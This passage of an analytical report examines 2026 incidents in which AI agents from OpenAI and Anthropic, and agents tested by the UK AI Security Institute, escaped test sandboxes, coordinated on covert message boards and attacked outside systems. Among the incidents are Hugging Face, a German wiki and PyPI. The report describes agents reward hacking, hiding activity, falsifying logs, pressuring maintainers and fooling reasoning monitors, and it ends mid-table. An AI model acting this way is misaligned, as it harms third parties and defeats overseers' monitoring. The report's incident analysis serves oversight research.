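OpenAI has not explained the decision. A plausible reason is that the test asked the agents to hack, so an alarm about hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was working. Staff also could not finish such tests if they stopped at every alarm. But the agents were supposed to attack practice programs, and this scan was of OpenAI's own research network. They were also supposed to be isolated from one another, and the responders had just found them exchanging messages. Either fact should have been enough to show that the sandbox was no longer working.

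The run continued, and by 29 June the agents could execute their own code on the package service. Stopping the run would have prevented that, but it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from new runs that OpenAI launched in July. It would have helped there only if somebody had then asked why isolated agents were communicating with each other and had delayed further tests until they knew.

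### 5 July: a repair that left part of the cause in place

Late on 4 July the package service crashed under the volume of the agents' activity. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and WIRED noted that the company has not explained the delay. Responders then found user accounts and software that no person had authorised, which meant that the agents had taken over the service completely. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running within six hours of opening the incident. They also blocked the flaw that the agents had used to gain control, and reported it to the software's maker on 6 July.

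As a response to a software vulnerability, this was quick and competent. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not know that the message board existed, or understand the significance of the agents' communication, even though OpenAI's own responders had linked the board to the same test only eight days earlier. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in August that "we weren't aware" of the agents' covert communication at that point, and that the working theory on the day had been wildly different from what OpenAI later learned.

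That lost connection affected what OpenAI repaired. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the message board but not what the models had learned. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up a new board on 8 July ran on a model that it had trained while the old board and the internet access were available. If the leaders had known about the May sighting and the June investigation, they would have had reason to suspect the model as well as the software. Anthropic's explanation of its own July intrusions shifted toward the model as a cause.

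OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. The earliest of these runs that Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 UTC. OpenAI's timeline shows agents reaching the open internet again at 00:06, about three hours later, so the repair had failed without OpenAI noticing.

### 11 to 21 July: the attack and its discovery

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face account credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the message board. Early the next morning agents obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they expanded their access from a single component to administrator level across several of the company's computing clusters. They ran code on 41 production servers, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging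 Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. By then, various people at OpenAI had known that its agents could reach the internet, were sharing information and had taken over an internal service while trying to pass a hacking test. Anyone who knew all three facts would have had reason to ask whether the attacker was one of OpenAI's models.

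A different attack finally alerted OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials on the package service, where agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents gained control of part of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also noted. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that two matched credentials it had already replaced.

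The agents' activity inside OpenAI played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI's alarm might never have gone off. OpenAI would then probably have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package service in their own records.

The break-in went undetected for nine days, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the delay as about a week. The wider sandbox failure began by 26 May at the latest, and how long it took to detect depends on who counts as able to respond. The delay was close to zero if the internal team that saw the agents online could have acted, but about eight weeks if only the leaders of incident response count.

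The public learned of the earlier signals even later. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated, said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention May or June. The company was still investigating and called these findings preliminary. On 5 August, its staff told a security conference that the agents' activity went back to May. Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that an internal team had seen some of this activity at the time and that responders had let the June run continue.

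OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a companion post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" instead. "Should have" fits the evidence better, at least for 27 June, when it was clear without hindsight that the agents were outside their limits. OpenAI also listed its weak handling and escalation of early warnings as a contributing cause, and called the whole incident a "warning shot".

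### The scale and purpose of the attack

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents that came across the board usually joined in quickly. Of the 533 agents active on it around the start of the attack, over 90% took part.

The attack faded partly by chance. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed those runs, but they could not establish what it was. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

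Accounts of the motive differ. In a post-mortem quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to cheat by finding material such as the benchmark's reference solutions. OpenAI's first statement gave much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

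The second explanation has better evidence, and it makes such behaviour harder to spot early. A reviewer who believes that an agent is looking for answers might watch it less closely once it has them, but these agents already had their answers when they began their most serious intrusion.

A few agents wrote that the activity was clearly unethical and declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for any agent that tried to warn a person and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. Nobody was reading the transcripts that contained these objections, because OpenAI had not applied its monitors of models' written reasoning to these tests.

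### Why the agents behaved this way

OpenAI names four patterns in the models' behaviour: reward hacking, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents.

Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, though these made up only 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Some of the 198 may only be very hard, but ExploitGym's creators had suspected that some of its tasks were impossible, and Wijk and colleagues cite their estimate as 30–40%. OpenAI also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers get. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox and find the board.

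Training had encouraged the probing by rewarding it. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this sort of out-of-bounds probing had become more common as the run went on.

The same review found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level during training, while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. Anyone watching only the overall rate would have missed this increase.

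Agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover attacking an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried that habit over to channels it had never approved.

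This combination of factors was not new in July. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task probed the same package service, and on 12 May another agent with a task it could not complete used that service to ask for help. By the end of the month agents were sharing what they found and reaching the internet. These events were precursors of the July attack, as the Davis-Besse incident was of the Three Mile Island accident. OpenAI nevertheless describes the attack as an outlier that came from a rare and unexpected combination of factors, which makes it sound like one of Perrow's system accidents.

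Missing safeguards made matters worse. OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitors it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company had already improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. An extra alarm would also have helped only if people had acted on it. The alarms of 27 June and 5 July both led to investigations that found real evidence.

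### What outside investigators could check

Without Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI would be the only source for the scale of the message board. OpenAI deserves credit for letting them in, and for inviting them back twice when they needed more data. On their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity. By the end they had about 1,300, covering a little over 90%.

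The investigators had much less access to the earlier warnings. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They saw only one transcript from before the package service was rebuilt on 6 July. The terms excluded the events in training, so they could not look into what the internal team saw in May. The decision of 27 June fell within the dates, but the seven questions they had agreed to answer were about the agents and the test, not how OpenAI's staff had responded.

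OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators said that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their findings.

The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not re-run the events with one detail changed. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They found errors in its analysis and bias in favour of the agents it was describing,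 and could not rule out that it had misled them. The two reports also differ on how reliable the agents' logs are. OpenAI found no tampering that affected the records its monitors rely on, while Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of their transcripts.

The public account of who at OpenAI saw what, and when, comes almost entirely from OpenAI, with some additions from journalists. People who worked on the case may know more, but some of them have fallen out with the company. Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (October 2026) that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff involved in the Hugging Face investigation. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

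The best evidence would be whatever the internal team wrote in late May and the on-call responders wrote on 27 June, before anyone knew the outcome. OpenAI has not published those messages. They may still become public, because the attorneys general of 15 American states have asked the company to preserve its records and Alabama's has issued a subpoena.

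## Which other AI incidents were found only by looking back?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. This led Anthropic to start searching its own records two days later, and by the end of September it had found break-ins going back to January and stray visa applications going back to August 2025. Meanwhile, two outside researchers used public information to find that agents apparently run by OpenAI had turned a German wiki into a message board. As far as the published accounts show, none of the affected organisations raised the alarm.

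### Detection lags from three days to 13 months

The table below lists six incidents in the order they began. Most of the dates for Anthropic's models come from the company's own reports. The dates for the homicide tip come from a Philadelphia police statement covered by CBS News in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. A State Department official gave the dates of the visa applications, according to *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet PJ Media. The White House said that Anthropic had discovered the misuse of government systems in late September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

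| Incident | Began | Discovered | Detection lag | Who found it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models submit 20 US visa applications | August 2025 (19 forms) and May 2026 (one) | Late September 2026 | About 13 months for the first 19 | Anthropic | None: the forms were incomplete and the department did not process them |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months | Anthropic | Unauthorised access, with few details public |
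| Three Claude models break into three organisations | April 2026 (the earliest) | 24 July 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic | Stolen credentials, copied and deleted data, malware run on 15 systems |
| OpenAI agents take over pages of a German wiki | May 2026 | August 2026 | Up to three months | OpenAI, and separately two outside researchers | More than 15,000 unwanted edits |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false homicide tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days | Anthropic | None: a spam filter stopped it |
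| Agents tested by the UK government target real people and software projects | 25 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | About three days | The testers' security team | No lasting harm found |

Most of these dates are firm, but accounts differ on when Anthropic told the Philadelphia police. The police say 7 October. ITmedia's Japanese report *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* gives 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. According to Search Engine Journal, the police called the delay in detection and reporting unacceptable. The State Department waited much longer. Anthropic contacted it on 8 October about forms, most of which had arrived the previous summer.

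The visa applications may have come from an ordinary form-filling exercise. Anthropic has described a research model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the form there. This happened several times in the same evaluation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Anthropic has not named the agency involved, so the link with the visa forms is likely but unconfirmed.

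How long the German wiki incident went unnoticed depends on whose knowledge counts. OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a site for programmers, to exchange tips on technical tasks, on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and on hiding what they were doing. The activity ran from May to June and went undetected until late August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, although a moderator had begun removing the pages in June, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which draws on reporting by Reuters. On 19 June an agent noted that the deletions seemed to be running in alphabetical order and suggested a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ. The moderator could not switch off the agents and had no obvious way of knowing whose they were.

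OpenAI could have switched the agents off, and some of its officials learned of the episode weeks before the public did. According to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, Reuters reported that employees who wanted to investigate met resistance, including from the company's legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. It also says the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so didn't belong in a report on it. The causes may have been unrelated, but in both cases agents left messages for one another on a service meant for something else, and an investigator would want to know that.

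Two outsiders, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd, found the wiki pages while looking for signs of unauthorised agent activity on the web. About half the usernames referred to OpenAI, and server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers had no access to the models' written reasoning, so they could establish what the agents had done much better than why.

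Other OpenAI cases have been reported in less detail. The testing firm Irregular discovered that OpenAI's models had been given internet access by mistake and had broken into a real website, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's models had also found an open internet connection in Irregular's environments. The site had the same name as a fictional company in the exercise, as did one of the targets in Anthropic's tests. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that OpenAI has also said its agents interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of American agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It also reports that the research laboratory Transluce found that agents thought to be OpenAI's had tried and failed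 to attack the Education Department's site. According to Sunny's *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Reuters found that agents had hijacked many other sites as well as the wiki.

### How Anthropic searched, and what it missed

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July by looking at tests of its models' hacking skills. That day it saw transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all tests of this kind. It identified three intrusions the next day. The following Monday it told Irregular and the affected organisations, except for one that it had still not managed to reach when it published its findings on 30 July.

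Working that quickly led Anthropic to miss a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on 9 September 2026, explains that the company relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents did much of the looking, because it had so many transcripts and wanted to disclose quickly. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, which Anthropic had asked to investigate independently. One of those transcripts recorded the January break-in.

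This was a failure of coverage. A more careful reader would not have helped, because no reader had been given the relevant transcripts. The discovery was partly a by-product of inviting outsiders in. If Anthropic had not needed to hand over a complete set of records, it might have kept reporting three incidents.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that runs its hacking tests, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, the exercises used to train its models, and logs of agents working for other agents. Anthropic first looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, and then had Claude review those. A person working full time and spending one minute on each would need more than 75 years. The break-ins themselves took between 10 and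 34 hours of activity.

By the end of this process, Anthropic had found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. It then looked for less serious cases and found some. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts these into four groups. Claude had exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool.

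Anthropic drew the line between the two levels of severity itself, and some cases fall close to it. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview could not get a university's public analysis tool to work. It found a script on the site that returned any requested file, used it to read the script's own code, and found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server. It then used the server to finish its calculations. Anthropic has a reasonable case for ranking this below the theft of user data, since the model was trying to complete a scientific task. But anyone who defines intrusion as running unauthorised commands on another organisation's computer would count this case, and the total would no longer be four.

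Anthropic has also extended its search to tests in which models were meant to have internet access. These were easy to overlook in July, when the company was looking for models that had got online when they weren't meant to. The Philadelphia tip came from a test with intended access, so a search for broken sandboxes would have missed it. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring work.

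### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

The longer investigation changed both the number of incidents and Anthropic's explanation of what caused them. In July the company had said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. By September it considered that claim too strong, because it had relied largely on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

To test those statements, researchers restarted the models partway through the original transcripts and changed the evidence they were given. Claude Mythos 5 had the worst results. It had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python users install their tools, and had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Stronger signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, although they should have made it stop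 if that belief had been driving its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic now calls this pattern biased reasoning instead of motivated reasoning, and still lists recklessness as the other main fault.

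Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the right name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clear instructions about permitted targets might therefore have prevented this intrusion, but it is less certain that they would have stopped Mythos 5.

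The most revealing change concerns the third model, an internal research version of Claude. It had stopped attacking when it realised that its target was real, and in July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But when researchers reran the transcript from different points, the model continued the attack most of the time, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. If so, Anthropic had judged the model by a lucky outcome, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants judged the spacecraft manager. It could correct the mistake only because, unlike NASA, it could repeat the event.

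Anthropic still had not found a single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in its training records but did not become more common as training went on, so the exercises did not seem to reward it directly. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident's faulty test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it remains uncertain how they would behave on the real internet.

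The company has not examined the January incident in the same depth. In its summary, it says only that the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. If that is accurate, one simple precaution would be to give every agent a way to hand back a task it cannot finish.

### A case caught within three days

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a comparable incident while it was still happening. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two practice networks, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

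In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When somebody publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

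On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within about an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then spent days working out what had happened. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had also traced an alarm to a hacking test, but they let the run continue.

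AISI noticed the behaviour quickly partly by chance. It had no system for watching the agents as they worked. General network monitoring raised the alarm because the agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI acknowledges that monitoring built for the test could have flagged the behaviour sooner, and it is auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

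Once AISI knew there was a problem, it could check all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading. No company can do that with hundreds of millions of transcripts. Rates also depend heavily on conditions. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Anthropic's July search had found six such runs among 141,006 across many models and tests. The 21% figure is a poor guide to how Mythos 5 behaves elsewhere, because AISI's task was difficult and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

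### Estimating the incidents nobody has found

According to Mint, an expert cited by Reuters suspects that the leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. Statistics can put rough limits on what a search has missed, but they can't help with incidents that companies haven't disclosed.

If incidents occur at a rate of r per run and a search catches a share p of them, the chance of catching none in n independent runs is about e^(−nrp). That chance falls to 5% when nrp is about 3, so if a search finds nothing, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/(np). For example, a company that checks 3,000 runs perfectly and finds no incidents can say that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. If its method catches only half of all incidents, it can say only that the rate is probably below one in 500.

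The same reasoning explains how Anthropic could review samples of its transcripts for months without suspecting anything. At the July rate of six intrusions in 141,006 runs, a random sample of 10,000 runs would contain no intrusions about 65% of the time, and even perfect reviewers would then find nothing. The chance of drawing such a sample was higher in practice because four of the six runs came from a single test.

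Anthropic's wider search found no new incident of comparable severity in 481 million transcripts. What that implies depends on p, which nobody knows.

| Share of incidents the search catches (p) | Upper bound on the rate of further serious incidents | Most to expect still unseen in these transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 144 million | Fewer than one |
| 50% | 1 in 80 million | 3 |
| 10% | 1 in 16 million | 27 |

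The last column is the upper bound times the number of transcripts times the share that the search misses, or 3(1 − p)/p. The number of transcripts cancels out, so a company can't make up for a weak detector by scanning a larger archive, which could also contain more incidents that the detector will miss.

The best available evidence about p is that the wider search found all four known incidents again. A method that caught only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four, so the true catch rate could be about half. At that rate, the same records could contain around three serious intrusions that the search missed. The test also favored the search, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents when it designed the search. A fairer test would be to have someone else hide realistic examples among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

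An AI reader can miss an important case. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5's written insistence that it was in a simulation led the monitor to classify the attack as causing no real harm. The search, which was a different tool, did find the attack. But if Claude reads Claude's transcripts, the most convincing rationalisations are the most likely to be missed, and some of the worst cases may contain them.

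The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but they are not. All four of Anthropic's known intrusions occurred in test environments built by the same outside firm. A million clean runs in a properly sealed environment give little information about another that has an open connection. For this sort of failure, the number of environments checked is therefore more informative than the number of transcripts. If the 481 million transcripts came from, say, 2,000 distinct environments, a perfect search that found no further faults would show only that fewer than about one environment in 670 was faulty.

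Another approach, capture-recapture, comes from wildlife research. A biologist marks a catch of fish, returns them to the lake, and later checks what share of a second catch is marked. If half are, the first catch was probably about half the population. The estimated total is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of fish caught both times. Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its wider search found those three and one more. The estimate is 3 × 4 ÷ 3, or four incidents, which suggests that none remain to be found.

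That result is far too reassuring. With numbers this small, a single case makes a large difference. If the wider search had found four incidents but only two of the first three, the estimate would have been six. More seriously, the method requires the two searches to be independent. Anthropic ran both, AI models did much of the reading in both, and the staff who designed the wider search knew what the July search had found. The biologist's estimate would likewise be too low if some fish avoided nets. Suppose ten incidents had occurred, and in six of them the model's reasoning would convince any AI reader that nothing real was at stake. Both searches could find only the other four, and the formula would still give a total of about four.

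Two searches with different weaknesses would give a better estimate. Von Arx and Byrd searched public web pages for traces left by agents, without seeing any transcripts, while the companies search transcripts and mostly don't see the websites. An AI reading transcripts may miss an incident that left thousands of odd edits on a wiki, while an incident that left no public trace may be obvious from the transcript. If OpenAI gave an outside body a confidential list of every external site it knows its agents misused, that body could compare it with what independent researchers have found. A small overlap would mean that many cases were missing from both lists. METR's investigation of Anthropic offers another partial check, because METR's agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents.

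### More incidents, or better searches?

The incidents in the table began over almost a year, from August 2025 to July 2026, but people recognised all of them between late July and late September 2026. Arranged by date of discovery, they look like a sudden outbreak, largely because that was when companies started looking.

Better searching can raise the count of incidents even if nothing else changes. If ten incidents happen every month and the share that companies catch rises from 10% to 60%, the monthly count goes from one to six. Lowering the threshold for what counts as an incident raises it further. Anthropic's total went from three incidents in July to four in September, and October added several groups of minor cases, even though many of the events in the later reports had happened before the July report came out.

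None of this rules out a real increase. Companies run far more agents than they did a year ago, and the agents are more capable. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models advanced. To separate the two explanations, a company would need to search old and new transcripts with the same method, group the incidents by when they began, and divide the count for each period by the number of runs in it. Anthropic can now do this for its own models, at least for the periods in which it kept records.

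The most recent months on such a graph will look quieter than they were. The lags range from two months to more than a year, so some incidents that began in autumn 2026 will probably come to light only in 2027. Epidemiologists adjust for a similar delay when they count recent infections. The table also understates how long AI incidents in general stay hidden, because it leaves out those that are still undiscovered, and their lags are still growing.

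Counts of suspicious transcripts are an even worse measure. Anthropic's first-stage scan flagged about 2.3 million transcripts for every serious incident the company confirmed. Nearly all of them only contained signs that a model might have accessed the internet, so a report that a company is reviewing thousands or millions of cases is weak evidence of how many incidents it has had.

### How serious were these incidents?

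Sceptics can fairly object that most of the newly discovered cases were minor, or arose in tests that invited bad behaviour. Anthropic says the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the four intrusions. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled what its agents did, and says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

Both parts of the objection are true, but of different incidents in the table. The serious break-ins happened in hacking tests, with the usual safeguards switched off. The visa forms and the homicide tip did little or no harm, but they don't appear to have come from hacking tests. Nothing in the prompt had encouraged Claude Haiku 4.5 to deceive the police. In another evaluation, the same model was told to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another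 confirmation page. One of the data cases happened while an Anthropic researcher was using Claude Mythos 5 for internal work. The model found that a state agency's public dashboard gave every visitor an access token, and it used one to query a database without paying.

No incident in the table was both severe and the product of ordinary use, which is good evidence against the most alarming interpretation. The evidence would be stronger if the searches had covered ordinary use as thoroughly, but the records Anthropic lists come mainly from its own tests, training and internal agents, where it is free to read everything. Customers' agents work under better safeguards but on a far wider range of websites. AISI says it sees no clear sign of trouble there, but it does not base this on a comparable search.

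The harm also stayed small because of barriers that the AI developers did not control. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it. AISI wrote that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The same behaviour could have ended differently with a more persuasive agent or a more tired maintainer.

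## Can an AI failure be too slow or too scattered to recognise?

The incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and others uncovered in 2026 were well hidden, but each had a date, a place and usually a transcript. Several researchers argue that some of the worst AI failures would have none of these. In their accounts, people lose control of something important through a long series of ordinary decisions, none of which is serious enough to report, even as a near miss.

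### How a failure could build up without an event

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave an early version of the argument in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure. A city can train a system by trial and error to lower reported crime, because it can count the reports. Training one to lower actual crime is harder, because some victims never come forward. While the system is weak, the actions that lower reported crime mostly lower actual crime too. A more powerful system can also lower the count in ways nobody wanted, such as by discouraging victims from reporting. When the city adopts a better measure, the same thing happens again. Meanwhile companies and governments hand more decisions to such systems, until anyone who wants to change course has to overcome the good figures and persuasive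 arguments that the systems excel at producing.

Christiano expected honest disagreement about whether anything was wrong, because many people really would be getting richer. He thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone badly.

The essay's other half describes a failure that does end in an event. Some AI systems might come to seek influence, and they would behave well in training because that keeps them in use. Developers would catch the obvious cases but leave in place the systems that sought influence more subtly. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster might then cause many of these systems to fail at once, when society could no longer manage without them.

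The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is one abrupt catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk begins with smaller harms, including manipulation, insecure software, surveillance and economic disruption, which interact and gradually weaken the institutions that help a society absorb shocks. Eventually a shock that the society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. An inquiry into the collapse would describe that shock but could easily miss the years of weakening before it. Turner's incubation period is a similar slow build-up, but his warning signs usually concerned one hazard, whereas Kasirzadeh's would be spread among regulators who have little reason to share information.

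In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over society without any sudden event. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. If AI can do most of that work more cheaply, every employer and ministry has a reason to switch, and those that refuse fall behind. The institutions then depend less on people and have less reason to look after them. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less to lose by ignoring its citizens, as is already true of some oil-rich states. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others, because companies that no longer need workers can still use their wealth to influence politics and culture. None of this requires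 an AI system to be hostile or deceive anyone. Nobody could calculate a detection lag for such a failure, because it has no clear start.

### Would there be time to correct it?

Slow damage gives people time to notice and change course, and they have often done so. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the springtime ozone layer over Antarctica had thinned dramatically since the 1970s. By September 1987 governments had agreed on a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to cut production of the chemicals responsible. AI might make such corrections easier, because an official or a voter could ask a capable AI adviser whether things were getting worse and what to do.

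The response to ozone depletion had other advantages besides time. Scientists had measured the ozone layer at the same Antarctic station since the 1950s, with instruments that the chemical industry did not control. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and they were able to develop substitutes. Governments had full power to regulate them. Christiano's mechanism would undermine this kind of measurement, because people would be relying on figures that AI systems had learned to improve. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would erode the power to regulate. Competition makes both problems worse, since a country that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on.

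In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) apply similar reasoning to ordinary workplaces. They argue that the most neglected failures look plausible, involve several components, develop over time and weaken the people and procedures that would have caught them. One example is "calibration debt", in which each satisfactory answer from an AI system makes users a little less likely to check the next one, so their reliance grows faster than the system's record justifies. Serious errors may be too rare to break the habit, and the first visible one may come in a high-stakes case. The paper is a perspective piece without new data, so it can't show how common this is.

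The larger theories have the same weakness. Incomes could rise and users could be satisfied during a slow failure, just as they could if AI were going well, so ten calm years would fit either outcome. The theories can be tested only if their proponents name something that should differ between the two, such as how often people manage to overrule an AI system's recommendation. The optimists are probably right if people keep the power to intervene for decades after the first clear trends appear, but if they lose it within a few years, they may agree on what is wrong too late to act on it.

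### Therac-25: six accidents, each treated as the only one

Nobody has yet observed a society-wide failure of this kind, but conventional software has caused smaller harms that recurred for years before anyone in charge recognised the cause. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three of them died of their injuries. Only 11 of the machines were in use. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

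| Date | Hospital | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
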